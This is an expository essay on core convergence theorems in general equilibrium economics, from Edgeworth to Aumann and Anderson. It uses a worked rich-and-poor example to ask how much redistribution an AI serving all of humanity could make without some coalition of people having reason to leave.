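# Core convergence in large economies and the stability of an AI that serves all of humanity

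## The question and the ideas it rests on

The core of an economy is the set of ways to divide its goods that no group of people can improve on by leaving with what they own and trading only among themselves. Economists have proved that, under precise conditions, the core of a very large market economy contains only the outcomes of competitive markets. This result is called core convergence, or core equivalence in its sharpest form. Economists wanted it mainly to explain where market prices come from. It also poses a problem for anyone who wants to share out a common benefit by some other rule, because in a large enough population some group would then do better by leaving.

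Suppose one AI system works for all of humanity. It produces things people want, such as medicine, energy or the use of its computing power. It also behaves the same way toward everybody, for instance in what it refuses to do. Somebody has to decide who gets how much of what it produces and how it should behave. Its principals are the people whose interests it should serve and who may consent to it or leave. There are billions of them, they own very different amounts, and they disagree.

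A natural first target for the AI is a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's well-being into one score for the AI to maximise. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues for including such functions in the reward used to train a model. But people who disagree about what the AI should do will mostly disagree about the formula too. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of game-theoretic methods for fitting AI to human preferences, observes that the behaviour of these methods depends strongly on which welfare function the designer picks.

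Aiming for stability seems to avoid the dispute. The designer looks for a target that no group of principals would want to abandon, and so does not have to compare one person's well-being with another's or take a side in ethics. Stability also matters for a practical reason, since a group that leaves may run its own AI, which duplicates costs and may bring the two systems into conflict. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) applies a similar idea to relations between humans and AIs, treating alignment as the design of stable cooperative equilibria in which both have reasons to go on cooperating. Stability among the principals themselves is a separate matter, for which economists have a precise notion.

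### Coalitions, blocking and the core

A person's endowment is what they own before any trade or transfer and can normally take with them if they leave. An allocation specifies who gets what, and it is feasible if the total given out is no more than what is available. A coalition is any group of principals that could act together, from one person to everyone. It blocks an allocation if it can make all its members better off using only what they can take with them. The core is the set of feasible allocations that no coalition can block. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, describes the test as what a group can secure "by its own efforts alone", with its members trading only among themselves.

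Two kinds of coalition give familiar conditions. Since a single person counts as a coalition, nobody in a core allocation gets less than they could get alone. Since everyone together also counts, a core allocation is Pareto efficient, which means that no feasible change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. (Strictly, blocking requires that every member gain, while a Pareto improvement needs only one gainer and no losers. The difference disappears when goods are divisible and people always want more of them, because the gainer can give everyone else a sliver.)

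Coalitions larger than one person but smaller than the whole group can rule out outcomes that no individual, nor the group as a whole, would object to. The textbook chapter *The Edgeworth Conjecture* gives an example with three people who share the same tastes and own (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3) units of two goods. If only individuals and the whole group could object, the second person might end up with a utility anywhere from 1 to about 1.72. But the first and third people together own three units of each good, enough for a joint utility of 3 out of the economy's total of 4. If the second person got more than 1, those two would have less than 3 between them and would do better on their own, so the second person gets exactly 1.

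The core can be empty. If three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, any two of them can take all of it, so under every division some pair could both get more. A market economy that has a competitive equilibrium always has a nonempty core. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and an allocation at which everyone gets the best bundle their endowment can buy and all markets clear.

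### An economy of rich and poor

A small numerical example illustrates these ideas. It has two goods, X and Y, and equal numbers of rich and poor people. Each rich person owns 12 units of X and 6 of Y, and each poor person owns 6 units of Y and no X. One can think of X as capital, which only the rich have, and Y as working time, which everybody has. Everyone's utility is √(XY), so a bundle of R units of each good gives utility R, and a person who has only one of the goods gets utility 0.

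Without trade, a rich person has √72, or about 8.49, and a poor person has 0. One rich and one poor person together own 12 of each good.

We can find the competitive equilibrium by setting the price of Y at 1 and calling the price of X p. With this utility, a person spends half their budget on each good, because the product of two amounts with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. A rich person's budget is 12p + 6 and a poor person's is 6, so together they spend (12p + 12)/2 on X. This must equal 12p, the cost of all 12 units of X, so p = 1. At that price, the rich person has 18 to spend and buys 9 of each good, while the poor person has 6 and buys 3 of each. The rich person has in effect traded 3 units of X for 3 of Y. The rich person's utility rises from 8.49 to 9 and the poor person's from 0 to 3, so most of the gain from trade goes to the poor person, who starts much lower.

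In this example, a coalition that owns A units of X and B of Y can achieve a total utility of √(AB) and split it among its members in any way, by giving each member some fraction of the X and the same fraction of the Y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no division gives a higher total. The efficient allocations for the whole economy that treat people of the same type alike therefore give each rich person R of each good and each poor person 12 − R. When R is below 9, the rich lose exactly as much utility relative to the market outcome as the poor gain, which gives a simple measure of redistribution.

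Equal shares (R = 6) are efficient but not in the core, because any rich person can withdraw alone and get 8.49. In an economy of one rich and one poor person, the core is every division with R between 8.49 and 12. The poor person can therefore get anything from 0 to 3.51, and the market outcome is one point in that range.

### Why a competitive equilibrium is always in the core

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some coalition blocks a competitive equilibrium. Each member then gets a new bundle that they prefer to their equilibrium bundle. The equilibrium bundle was the best they could afford, so at the equilibrium prices the new bundle must cost more than their endowment is worth. The members' new bundles together therefore cost more than their combined endowments are worth. But the coalition has only those endowments to hand out, so the two totals must be equal. Hence no coalition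 can block the equilibrium.

In the rich-and-poor economy, one can also check this directly. A coalition of a rich and b poor people owns 12a units of X and 6a + 6b of Y. Its total utility is the square root of the product of those two numbers, which is never more than half their sum, 9a + 3b. The same people get a total of 9a + 3b in equilibrium, so they cannot all gain by leaving.

The proof depends on what a group can use after it leaves, but not on how many people there are or how unequal they are. *The Edgeworth Conjecture* extends the proof to economies with production, provided that output grows in proportion to inputs and every coalition may use the common technology. An AI that serves everyone is common technology of this kind, but it is far from obvious that a group could keep using it after leaving.

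### The two welfare theorems

The first welfare theorem is the claim that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. If people always want more, it follows from the same proof, with everyone as the coalition.

Conversely, by the second theorem, every Pareto efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some assignment of endowments, provided that people prefer mixed bundles to extreme ones and some technical conditions hold. Readers often take this to mean that markets are compatible with any degree of equality, which is true in one sense. In the example, transferring 6 units of X from each rich person to a poor one leaves everybody with 6 of each good. The prices are then equal, and nobody wants to trade.

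The theorem applies only after that reassignment, and it gives the rich no reason to accept the transfer. A rich person who can still leave with the original 12 and 6 would get 8.49 by leaving and only 6 by accepting. Efficiency depends only on total resources, whereas the core depends on who owns them. Whether the second theorem helps an AI that wants to redistribute therefore depends on whether people who leave would take their original endowment or the reassigned one.

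### Edgeworth's conjecture

The link between bargaining and markets goes back to Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Edgeworth called a contract a final settlement if no new bargain among the competitors could change it, and asked how many such settlements there are. Two isolated bargainers have a range of them. He added a second buyer and seller of the same kind as the first, then a third pair, and argued that the range narrows each time until, with an unlimited number of competitors, only the market outcome is left. Debreu and Scarf (1963) gave the first general proof for economies that grow by adding copies of the same traders.

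Edgeworth did not expect real economies to reach that point. He thought trade unions and cooperatives would break up the field of competition, leave outcomes undetermined again, and create a general demand for "a principle of arbitration", which he hoped to find in utilitarianism. An AI that divides benefits among billions of people would be this sort of arbiter, and the size of the core measures how much is left for it to decide.

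### The argument under test

Applied to such an AI, these ideas give a short argument:

1. The target of an AI that serves everyone must be stable, so that no group of principals has reason to leave.
2. A target is stable in this sense only if it lies in the core.
3. The core of a large economy contains only competitive equilibria.
4. So the target must be market-like, and transfers beyond the market outcome are unstable.

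If the argument is sound, the AI has very little choice about how much to give each person. In an economy of billions of rich and poor people, it would have to deliver 9 to each rich person and 3 to each poor one. Even 8.5 and 3.5 would give some group a reason to leave.

"Market-like" describes only the result, however it is reached. HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture* interprets Edgeworth as believing that people never take prices as given, and as claiming only that bargaining among enough of them leads to the same outcome as a price system. An AI could likewise compute the 9 and the 3 and hand them out without anyone trading.

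Premise 1 is partly a value judgement, so no theorem can establish it. A stable division need not be fair. In the example, a poor person can secure nothing alone and gets something only because the rich do better with the poor than without them. People also stay in arrangements they could profit by leaving, because they feel loyal or think the terms are just. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* discusses Kant's distinction between an armistice, which rests on prudence, and a peace that binds the parties by duty. A core allocation is an armistice in these terms, though an armistice among billions of parties may be quite valuable.

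Premise 2 assumes something about what leavers can take with them and whether they can organise at all, although it looks like a definition. Premise 3 is a theorem about private goods that holds when its conditions are met. Economists are still working on it. *The Core in a Distributional Economy* (Greinecker and Podczeck, 2026) proves it from the distribution of people's characteristics alone, without listing the individuals. The conclusion leaves unstated that "market-like" means market-like starting from the endowments people happen to have now.

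A limited search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no published work that makes this argument in full for an AI, though parts of it exist. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, proves a version of the first welfare theorem for an economy with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. The theorem requires that the question of whose welfare counts be settled before trade begins. It also requires that the objectives of an AI trading on someone's behalf match what that person wants, or that prices reflect the cost of the difference. The theorem concerns efficiency, and some group might still leave an efficient outcome. A second paper, *Post-AGI Economies: Superposition and the Second Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2026), deals with the second theorem.

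*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies the core to language models that write a joint statement for a group. If a lottery over statements maximises the product of the participants' utilities, it lies in the core, and so does a text generator that reproduces the lottery. The participants share a text, and none of them brings property to the group.

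The game theory that Cai and colleagues set out for alignment with many parties rests on Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The core is a stronger requirement because it also covers groups of players acting together. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) drops the assumption of one shared AI. According to the paper, most research on serving diverse values tries to make a single AI represent many views better. The paper instead favours a decentralised ecosystem, or market, with many sources of authority over AI. A group that wants to leave would then have alternatives.

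Seven model economies put the steps of the argument to the test. They differ mostly in what a departing group has at its disposal.

| Model economy | What a departing group has | Step under test |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of owner, copied many times | Its members' own goods | Premise 3, as the economy grows |
| A population in which nobody carries weight | Its members' own goods | Premise 3, in its exact form |
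| An AI that leavers can copy, or one that they lose | Its own goods, multiplied by whatever AI it can run | Premise 2 |
| Equal budgets before trade | A budget that somebody has reassigned in advance | The conclusion's silence about whose endowments count |
| One shared good paid for by contributions | Its own goods, from which it must pay for a shared good of its own | Premise 3, without private goods only |
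| One shared decision | A share of the decision equal to its share of the population | Premise 2 |
| A majority that can tax, a minority that can withhold | Votes, and the power to keep its goods out of use | Premise 2 |

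## Two types of owner, copied many times: the Debreu–Scarf theorem

With one rich and one poor person, the core allows an AI to give the rich person anything from 8.49 to 12 and the poor person the rest. The first model adds more people of these two types to show how much of that range remains.

Edgeworth added traders to his economy by copying existing ones, "for the sake of illustration (not of argument)" (quoted in Barman and Echenique, 2019, *The Edgeworth Conjecture with Small Coalitions and Approximate Equilibria in Large Economies*). Debreu and Scarf also used copies in their 1963 theorem. The r-fold replica of an economy contains r people of each type, and people of the same type have the same endowment and preferences. With r = 4 billion, the rich-and-poor economy has about as many people as the world.

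The theorem applies when there are finitely many types with the same number of copies of each, all goods are private and divisible, and everyone owns some of every good. Preferences must be continuous (a small enough change to a bundle does not reverse a strict preference), monotone (more of any good is better) and strictly convex (a mixture of two different, equally good bundles is better than either). Under these conditions, an allocation that lies in the core of every replica, however large, is a competitive equilibrium.

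An allocation here means one bundle for each type, so we can speak of the same allocation in economies of different sizes. A bigger replica contains every coalition that a smaller one does, so allocations can leave the core as r grows, but none can enter it. A competitive equilibrium always stays in the core because no coalition of any size blocks it. The theorem implies that any allocation that is not a competitive equilibrium leaves the core once r is large enough.

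### Identical people get identical bundles

People of the same type always get the same bundle in a core allocation, so we can describe the allocation by one bundle per type. To see why in the example, suppose there are two rich and two poor people, and the AI gives each rich person 9 units of each good, one poor person 2 and the other 4. The poor person with 2 and either rich person have a combined utility of 9 + 2 = 11. Together they own 12 units of each good, which could give them a combined utility of 12, so both can gain by leaving.

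In the general proof, the worst-treated person of each type joins a coalition. The coalition owns one endowment of each type, which is exactly enough to give each member the average of the bundles their type receives. If some type's bundles differ, strict convexity makes the average better than the worst of them, so that type's representative gains. Nobody else in the coalition loses, and the person who gains can give the others a small amount, so the coalition blocks.

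This coalition has only one member of each type, so, as Barman and Echenique point out, equal treatment holds even if no larger group can organise. If an AI in the rich-and-poor economy wanted to give one of two people of the same type more than the other, perhaps because of a past injustice, a group of two could block the allocation.

### How prices come out of blocking

The rest of the proof uses net trades, which list what a person gains and gives up relative to their endowment. A rich person who moves from (12, 6) to (9, 9) makes the net trade (−3, +3).

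Take an allocation that is in the core of every replica. For each type i, let Pᵢ be the set of net trades that would make a person of that type better off than the allocation does. Let P be the set of all weighted averages of trades from all the Pᵢ, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The argument below follows *Core of a replica economy* (Border, 2006) and *Lecture Notes for February 22* (Starr, 2010).

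The first step is to show that P does not contain zero. If it did, there would be preferred trades zᵢ and weights aᵢ with Σaᵢzᵢ = 0. Suppose the weights were 2/3 for one type and 1/3 for the other. Two people of the first type and one of the second could then carry out these trades among themselves, because what some gave up would be exactly what the others received. All three would gain, so they would block the allocation, which contradicts the assumption that it is in the core.

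Weights need not be such convenient fractions, and a coalition cannot include part of a person. Starr therefore multiplies each weight aᵢ by a large number K, rounds Kaᵢ up to a whole number nᵢ, and puts nᵢ people of type i in the coalition. Starr then scales each of their trades by Kaᵢ/nᵢ, so that the trades still add up to zero. As K grows, this factor approaches 1, and by continuity people still prefer the slightly smaller trade to the allocation. This step needs a large economy because a small one may not have enough people to make up the right proportions.

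Next, P is convex, since it contains all averages of its members. A convex set that does not contain zero lies on one side of some hyperplane through zero (a line when there are two goods, a plane when there are three). So there is a list of numbers p, not all zero, such that p·z ≥ 0 for every z in P. To compute p·z, we multiply each quantity in the trade z by the corresponding number in p and add the results.

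These numbers are the prices, and p·z is the net cost of a trade z. No price can be negative, because a person who prefers a trade also prefers it with more of any good added, and adding enough of a good with a negative price would make p·z negative.

In economic terms, the inequality means that any bundle someone prefers to their allocated one costs at least as much as their endowment is worth. There are preferred bundles arbitrarily close to the allocated one, so the allocated bundle also costs at least that much. But the allocation distributes exactly what people own, so the total cost of the bundles equals the total value of the endowments. Each person's bundle must therefore cost exactly what their endowment is worth.

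We must still rule out a better bundle that costs exactly the person's budget. If one existed, a slightly scaled-down version would still be better but would cost less than the budget, which the inequality rules out. This argument requires a positive budget, which owning some of every good guarantees. The poor people in the example own no X, but their budget is still positive because their 6 units of Y have a positive price.

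Each assumption has a definite job in the proof:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Finitely many types, copied equally often | The replica must contain as many people of each type as the blocking coalition needs |
| Strictly convex preferences | Equal treatment; they also let all members of one type make the same trade |
| More is always better | Members who gain can compensate the others; prices are not negative; people spend their whole budget |
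| Continuous preferences | Rounding to whole numbers of people, and the last step about budgets |
| Everyone owns some of every good | The last step, which needs positive budgets |
| Private goods | A coalition's trades only have to add up to zero among its own members |

When every owner is copied the same number of times, no owner remains large relative to the economy as it grows. *Core equivalence with large agents* (2021) constructs economies in which one large participant exploits a mass of small ones, and no prices support the resulting core allocation.

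The assumption that people always want more may also seem wrong for some of what an AI provides, since nobody wants an unlimited amount of a medicine. Economists have studied people whose wants can be satisfied. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (2026) reviews this work and proves a related convergence result for markets that match people to objects, using a stricter version of the core and a more elaborate kind of price.

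### The shrinking range

We can calculate the core of the rich-and-poor economy directly. By equal treatment and efficiency, each rich person again gets R of each good and each poor person gets 12 − R. A coalition of k rich and m poor people can achieve a total utility of √(72k(k + m)) on its own, while under the allocation its members have kR + m(12 − R). The coalition blocks the allocation if the first total is larger.

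The coalition that does most to limit transfers to the poor contains every rich person and all but one of the poor. Its condition for not leaving gives the most that a poor person can get with r pairs:

12 − R ≤ 6 / (1 + √(1 − 1/(2r)))

At the other end, the coalition of all the poor and all but one of the rich limits what the rich can get. (With a single pair, these coalitions are just one rich or one poor person alone.)

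| Pairs (r) | Lowest R in the core | Coalition that sets the lower limit | Highest R in the core | Coalition that sets the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.485 | 1 rich | 12 | 1 poor |
| 2 | 8.785 | 2 rich, 1 poor | 9.303 | 1 rich, 2 poor |
| 10 | 8.962 | 10 rich, 9 poor | 9.041 | 9 rich, 10 poor |
| 100 | 8.996 | 100 rich, 99 poor | 9.004 | 99 rich, 100 poor |

A second pair already removes most of the range. With a hundred pairs, the AI can choose only the third decimal place.

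### A transfer that fails with two pairs

Suppose the AI gives each rich person 8.7 and each poor person 3.3. Compared with the market outcome of 9 and 3, each rich person gets 0.3 less and each poor person 0.3 more. With one pair this is stable, because the rich person would have only 8.49 alone.

With two pairs, both rich people can leave with one of the poor. The three of them own 24 units of X and 18 of Y, which gives a total utility of √432, or about 20.785. The AI was giving them 8.7 + 8.7 + 3.3 = 20.7. If they share the difference equally, each rich person gets 8.728 and the poor person 3.328. For example, each rich person could get about 10.08 units of X and 7.56 of Y, and the poor person 3.84 of X and 2.88 of Y. Each rich person then trades 1.92 of X for 1.56 of Y, and the poor person trades 3.12 of Y for 3.84 of X. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, these net trades average to zero, as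 in the first step of the proof.

One poor person would help to end the transfer to the poor because they would keep what it gave them and get slightly more. The other poor person would be left with 6 units of Y, no X and a utility of 0. The two poor people could save the transfer by agreeing that neither will leave, since the rich have nothing to gain by leaving without them. But each of them would do better by breaking the agreement, and would do very badly if the other broke it first.

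The arithmetic also shows why size matters. At the market outcome, two rich people and one poor person would have 9 + 9 + 3 = 21. On their own they can reach only 20.785, a loss of 0.215, because they have too much X for their Y. But they gain 0.3 because they no longer fund the second poor person's transfer.

In a larger economy, a coalition that leaves out one poor person still saves one transfer, but it loses less and less from the imbalance. With r pairs, the loss is about 0.375/r. The largest stable transfer above the market outcome equals this loss, so it falls at the same rate.

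For four billion pairs, it is about 0.00000000009 units per person. If a poor person's 3 units were worth $3,000 a year, the AI could add about a ten-millionth of a dollar to that. Under this model's assumptions, premise 3 is therefore true for all practical purposes.

The same process protects the poor. With one pair, a division that gives the rich person nearly everything is stable, because the poor person has no one else to trade with. Suppose instead there are two pairs, and each rich person gets 9.4 and each poor person 2.6. One rich person and both poor people own 12 units of X and 18 of Y, enough for a total of 14.697. That is more than the 14.6 they were getting, so they leave. The rich must now compete for the poor people's Y, and neither can hold the poor far below 3.

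As the economy grows, the core loses far more outcomes that are bad for the poor than outcomes that are good for them. With one pair, the core extends 3 units beyond the market outcome in favour of the rich but only about 0.5 in favour of the poor. The theorem should reassure anyone who fears that an AI would let the rich take all the gains from cooperation. It is bad news mainly for those who want the poor to have more than the market would give them.

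### How fast the core shrinks in general

The example's rate of 1/r is typical but not universal. *The rate of convergence of the core of an economy* (Debreu, 1975) covers replica economies with any finite number of types and goods. It shows that, for almost all endowments, the distance between the core and the set of competitive equilibria falls at least as fast as the inverse of the number of people. The result requires twice-differentiable preferences and some further technical conditions.

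The qualifier "almost all" is necessary because, as Debreu recounts, Lloyd Shapley found replica economies whose cores converge arbitrarily slowly. Shapley conjectured that such cases were exceptional. Debreu proved that the exceptional endowments form a closed set of measure zero, so endowments picked at random have probability zero of being exceptional.

Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, reports a theorem by Birgit Grodal that gives the same rate for large finite economies even without exact copies. The economy's distribution of tastes and endowments must be close to a regular one, roughly, one where small changes in the economy move equilibrium prices only a little.

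Cheng (1981), in *What is the Normal Rate of Convergence of the Core? (Part I)*, concludes that the core normally converges at a rate of one over the number of people when preferences are smooth, but not when indifference curves may have kinks.

When utility has kinks, the core may not shrink as the economy is copied. In an extreme version of the example, suppose X and Y are useful only in equal amounts, so a person's utility is the smaller of the two quantities. A rich person alone gets 6, since the extra X is useless without more Y. A coalition with at least as many rich as poor members can produce 6 per member, and the allocation gives them at least that in total if R is 6 or more. A coalition with more poor than rich members can produce 12 for each rich member, and again the allocation gives them at least that in total. So every division from R = 6 to R = 12 is in the core, whether there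 is one pair or four billion.

Full equality is thus stable in this version. It is also a competitive equilibrium, at a price of zero for X. Indeed, every division in the range is an equilibrium at some price, so "market-like" no longer narrows anything down. (These preferences violate the theorem's assumptions, but its conclusion still holds here.)

But this freedom exists only when each person has exactly 6 units of Y. With slightly less, Y would be the scarce good and equality would be the only equilibrium. With slightly more, X would be scarce and the rich would take everything.

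Preferences close to but not at this extreme still allow only small stable transfers in a large economy. Economists measure how easily people replace one good with another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for √(XY) and 0 when the goods are useful only together. For smooth preferences in between, with the same endowments, the largest stable transfer is about 0.375/r divided by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, it is ten times larger than for √(XY), but still only about a billionth of a unit for four billion pairs.

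An AI may also have a choice when an economy has several equilibria. Shapley and Shubik (1977), in *An Example of a Trading Economy With Three Competitive Equilibria*, give a numerical case with smooth preferences. However many times this economy is replicated, its core contains all three equilibria, so it cannot shrink to a single point. An AI serving such an economy could pick the equilibrium that was best for the poor, and no coalition would block it.

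### Small groups are enough

With four billion pairs, the coalition that sets the limit on transfers includes everyone except one poor person. Nearly eight billion people seem very unlikely to organise a departure to save a single transfer of about a ten-billionth of a unit, which they would then have to share. A more realistic question is how much an AI could transfer if only small groups can organise.

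In the example, a coalition with one more rich than poor member is the smallest that can block a given transfer:

| Transfer to each poor person above the market's 3 | Smallest blocking coalition |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 people |
| 0.1 | 9 people |
| 0.01 | 75 people |
| 0.001 | 751 people |

These numbers do not depend on how many people live in the economy, as long as it has enough of each type to form the coalition. If no group of more than 74 people could organise, the AI could raise a poor person's utility from 3 to 3.01. A transfer of a tenth of their income would be stable only if groups of three could not form. The difficulty of organising therefore protects very little redistribution in this model. However, the model assumes that three people on their own can use their goods as well as the whole of humanity can, which may be false once an AI does the production.

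Barman and Echenique prove more generally that an allocation is approximately competitive if no coalition of at most κ people can block it and κ is large enough. This means that, at some prices, the cost of each person's bundle is within ε of the value of their endowment, and nobody can get a better bundle for noticeably less. The required κ grows roughly with h²ℓ/ε², where h is the number of types and ℓ the number of goods, but it does not grow with the population.

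Their theorem needs utility functions with more curvature than √(XY), so it does not strictly cover the example. It also needs at least κ copies of each type, which is hard to satisfy with real people because they differ in so many ways that each may be a separate type. Barman and Echenique contrast markets for corn or steel, where nobody is special, with the market for professional footballers, where each player is to some degree unique and can bargain for more. The theorem does not remove this room for bargaining for people with rare skills or possessions, so an AI that served them would have to leave them some.

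The same paper contains an algorithm that efficiently determines whether some prices would make a proposed allocation approximately competitive without taxes or subsidies. Finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in some economies, so a designer may find it easier to check a proposed division than to compute a market-like one.

### Laboratory tests

The theory assumes that a group will leave whenever all its members can gain. Economists have tested this assumption in a simpler market, where each buyer wants one unit of a good and each seller has one to sell. *An Experiment on the Core* (Yan and Friedman, 2008) describes the prediction that if all buyers are alike and all sellers are alike, the side with fewer people gets the entire gain from trade.

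Suppose three buyers each value the good at 10, and four sellers have no use for it. If three sellers charge 4, the fourth sells nothing and will offer one of the buyers a price of 2, which benefits them both. At any positive price, the seller left without a sale has a reason to undercut the others, so only a price of zero is in the core. The four sellers could avoid this by agreeing to keep the price up and share the proceeds. Their position is much like that of the two poor people whose transfer depends on neither of them leaving.

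Yan, Friedman and Munro (2016), in *An experiment on a core controversy*, tested this example in the laboratory with one extra buyer or seller. They used several sets of trading rules, some of which made collusion easier. Successful collusion was relatively rare even under those rules, and became rarer over time. The side with fewer traders typically took a disproportionate share of the gains, as the core predicts.

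This supports the idea that people will abandon their own side for a better offer. It is only indirect evidence for the Debreu–Scarf theorem, because the predicted outcome is the same with three buyers and four sellers as with three thousand and four thousand, so the experiment does not test convergence. A market with divisible goods and a growing number of copies would be a closer test. Laboratory participants also lack the shared history or loyalty that might hold a real group of poor people together for longer.

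With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the core of such a market is wide at every size, since any common price from 0 to 10 is stable. Experiments on related matching markets suggest that the core is then a poor guide to the outcome people reach. In *Decentralized Matching with Transfers*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) had participants on two sides form pairs and divide what each pair produced. In markets with equal numbers on both sides, none of the existing theories that single out part of the core explained individual payoffs, but a model of individual bargaining did. Whether an equal split within pairs was stable also affected who matched with whom and total output, though under standard core theory it should have affected neither.

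## A population in which nobody carries weight: Aumann's theorem and its limits

The replica theorem requires exact copies of a few types of people, but real people differ in what they own and want. Aumann removed this requirement in 1964. He argued that each person in a finite economy has some influence on the outcome, however slight, so no finite model fully captures perfect competition. He therefore modeled the economy as a continuum of people, one for every point on the line from 0 to 1. Physicists similarly treat a fluid as continuous, although it consists of finitely many molecules.

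### The continuum model

A coalition is now a set of points on the line, and its size, or measure, is the total length it covers. The people between 1/4 and 1/2 make up a quarter of the population. Any finite group has measure zero, and HET Website's *The Continuum Economy* points out that this is true even of a quadrillion people. We use integrals instead of sums to add up what people own or receive. Coalitions of measure zero do not count, so the core contains every feasible allocation that no coalition of positive measure can block.

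Aumann's theorem states that this core is exactly the set of competitive equilibrium allocations. It holds when everyone wants more of every good, preferences are continuous, somebody owns some of each good, and a technical condition lets us measure the set of people who prefer one allocation to another. People may all be different, and they don't have to own some of every good, prefer mixtures to extremes, or even be able to rank every pair of bundles.

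Suppose everyone still has the utility √(XY), but no two people own the same bundle, and the population owns as much X as Y in total. The equilibrium price of X is again 1, and each person's utility is half the sum of what they own, so a person with 10 units of X and 4 of Y gets 7. By Aumann's theorem, the core contains only this equilibrium allocation. To stay in the core, an AI serving this population could depart from the market outcome only for a group of measure zero.

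A continuum also rules out the small transfers that could survive in the replica economy. In the replica economy, a coalition had to leave out at least one whole poor person, and the loss from the resulting imbalance in its goods could exceed the transfer it saved. In a continuum, it can leave out as small a fraction of the poor as it likes. As that fraction shrinks, the loss from the imbalance falls faster than the saving, so some coalition can block even a tiny transfer.

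### The proof, and why preferences need not be convex

The proof has the same outline as the one for replicas, but it differs in how it shows that no weighted average of the trades people would prefer to a core allocation leaves a surplus of every good.

Suppose, to the contrary, that some average of preferred trades leaves a surplus of every good. By continuity, we can replace these trades with nearby ones in rational quantities that someone still prefers. There are only countably many rational trades, so the people who prefer one that almost nobody else prefers have measure zero in total, and Aumann can discard them at the start. Each trade in the average then appeals to a group of positive measure. He gives the surplus to one further group and picks a part of each group in proportion to its trade's weight in the average. The trades of these parts add up to zero, so the parts form a blocking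 coalition.

The continuum simplifies two steps of the proof. Coalitions can have any proportions, so there is no need to round to whole people. Preferences also don't have to be convex. The replica proof used convexity so that all members of a type could make the same average of two trades, but in the continuum half a group can make one trade and half the other. Everyone wants more of every good, so every price must be positive, and anyone who owns anything has a positive budget.

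HET Website's *Aumann's Core Equivalence Theorem* illustrates this smoothing with circles that each have a dent in a different place. The more of these circles we add up, the rounder the sum looks. Its proof uses Lyapunov's theorem, which implies that the totals a continuum of individuals can reach form a convex set even if no individual's preferences are convex.

The same smoothing ensures that an equilibrium exists. Suppose three people each own 6 units of X and 6 of Y and have the utility √(X² + Y²), so they would rather have 12 of one good than 6 of both. If one good is cheaper, all three want only that good. If the prices are equal, each wants 12 units of one good, but the 18 units of each good cannot be divided into lots of 12, so no prices clear the markets. In a continuum of such people, equal prices clear the markets, with half the people taking X and half taking Y. Aumann's *Existence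 of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1966) proved that an equilibrium always exists in such a market, with or without convex preferences.

This matters for an AI because many real choices are of this kind. Someone may want to live in either of two cities but not spend half the year in each. Even when people have such tastes, a coalition can still block a non-market allocation if the population is large enough.

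### What is left for eight billion people

No real population is a continuum. Anderson (1978), in *An Elementary Core Equivalence Theorem*, brought the result back to finite economies without copies or convex preferences. Versions of the theorem differ in their constants. In a common one, the economy has I people and L goods, M is the largest amount of any one good that anyone owns, and the prices add up to 1. For every core allocation there are then prices p such that

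(1/I) Σ |p·(xᵢ − ωᵢ)| ≤ 2LM/I

(1/I) Σ sᵢ ≤ 4LM/I

Here ωᵢ is person i's endowment and xᵢ is the bundle they receive. The first line limits the average gap between the value of people's bundles and the value of their endowments. In the second line, sᵢ is the most person i could save at these prices while getting something they like better. In a competitive equilibrium, both averages are zero.

The number of goods, L, enters the proof through the Shapley–Folkman theorem, which is about sums of many sets. When we average the preferred trades of many people, all but at most L of them can make a trade they actually prefer, and the rest would have to make a mixture of such trades. The proof leaves the rest out of the coalition, which therefore loses at most LM units of any good. That amount is fixed, so it matters less as the population grows.

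In the rich-and-poor economy, L is 2 and M is 12. With eight billion people, the average budget gap is at most 48 divided by eight billion, or 0.000000006 units.

Anderson's theorem is weaker than it looks, because it limits how far an allocation can be from satisfying the equilibrium conditions, not how far it can be from an equilibrium. Suppose the AI gives each poor person ε more than the market would. If we also lower the price of X slightly, everyone's new bundle costs exactly what their endowment is worth. People could then save by switching to an equally good bundle, but only about ε²/3 on average. The bound therefore allows transfers of up to about 17/√I, or roughly 0.0002 units for eight billion people, while the exact calculation for replicas allowed only 0.00000000009 units. If a poor person's 3 units are again worth $3,000 a year, Anderson's theorem by itself permits a transfer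 of about 19 cents.

The bound also applies to an average. The total budget gap can be as large as 48 units, whatever the population size, and could fall on a few people, so the theorem does not guarantee that any particular person gets close to the market outcome.

Unequal ownership weakens the bound further. If the population owns the same total of each good, the bound on the average gap, as a share of the average budget, is 2L times the largest share of any good that one person owns, where L is the number of goods. With two goods and a largest share of 1%, the bound is 4%, however many other people there are. If the largest share were 25%, the bound would be 100% and would rule out almost nothing.

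### How large a blocking coalition has to be

The coalition that sets the limit on transfers in a replica economy contains nearly everyone. In a continuum economy, a small fraction of the population can block any allocation outside the core, as Schmeidler proved in *A Remark on the Core of an Atomless Economy* (1972).

The proof uses Lyapunov's theorem, by which any coalition that can block contains a part with exactly one thousandth of its size and one thousandth of its total net trade in each good. The whole coalition's trades add up to zero, so the part's do too, and its members can leave by themselves and make the same trades.

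Birgit Grodal's *A Second Remark on the Core of an Atomless Economy* (1972) also restricted who the members could be. According to Evren and Hüsseinov's *Theorems on the core of an economy with infinitely many commodities* (2008), the coalition can consist of a few small groups, each made up of people with similar tastes and endowments. It never needs more groups than there are goods. With two goods, a few rich people who resemble each other and a few poor people who resemble each other can form the coalition.

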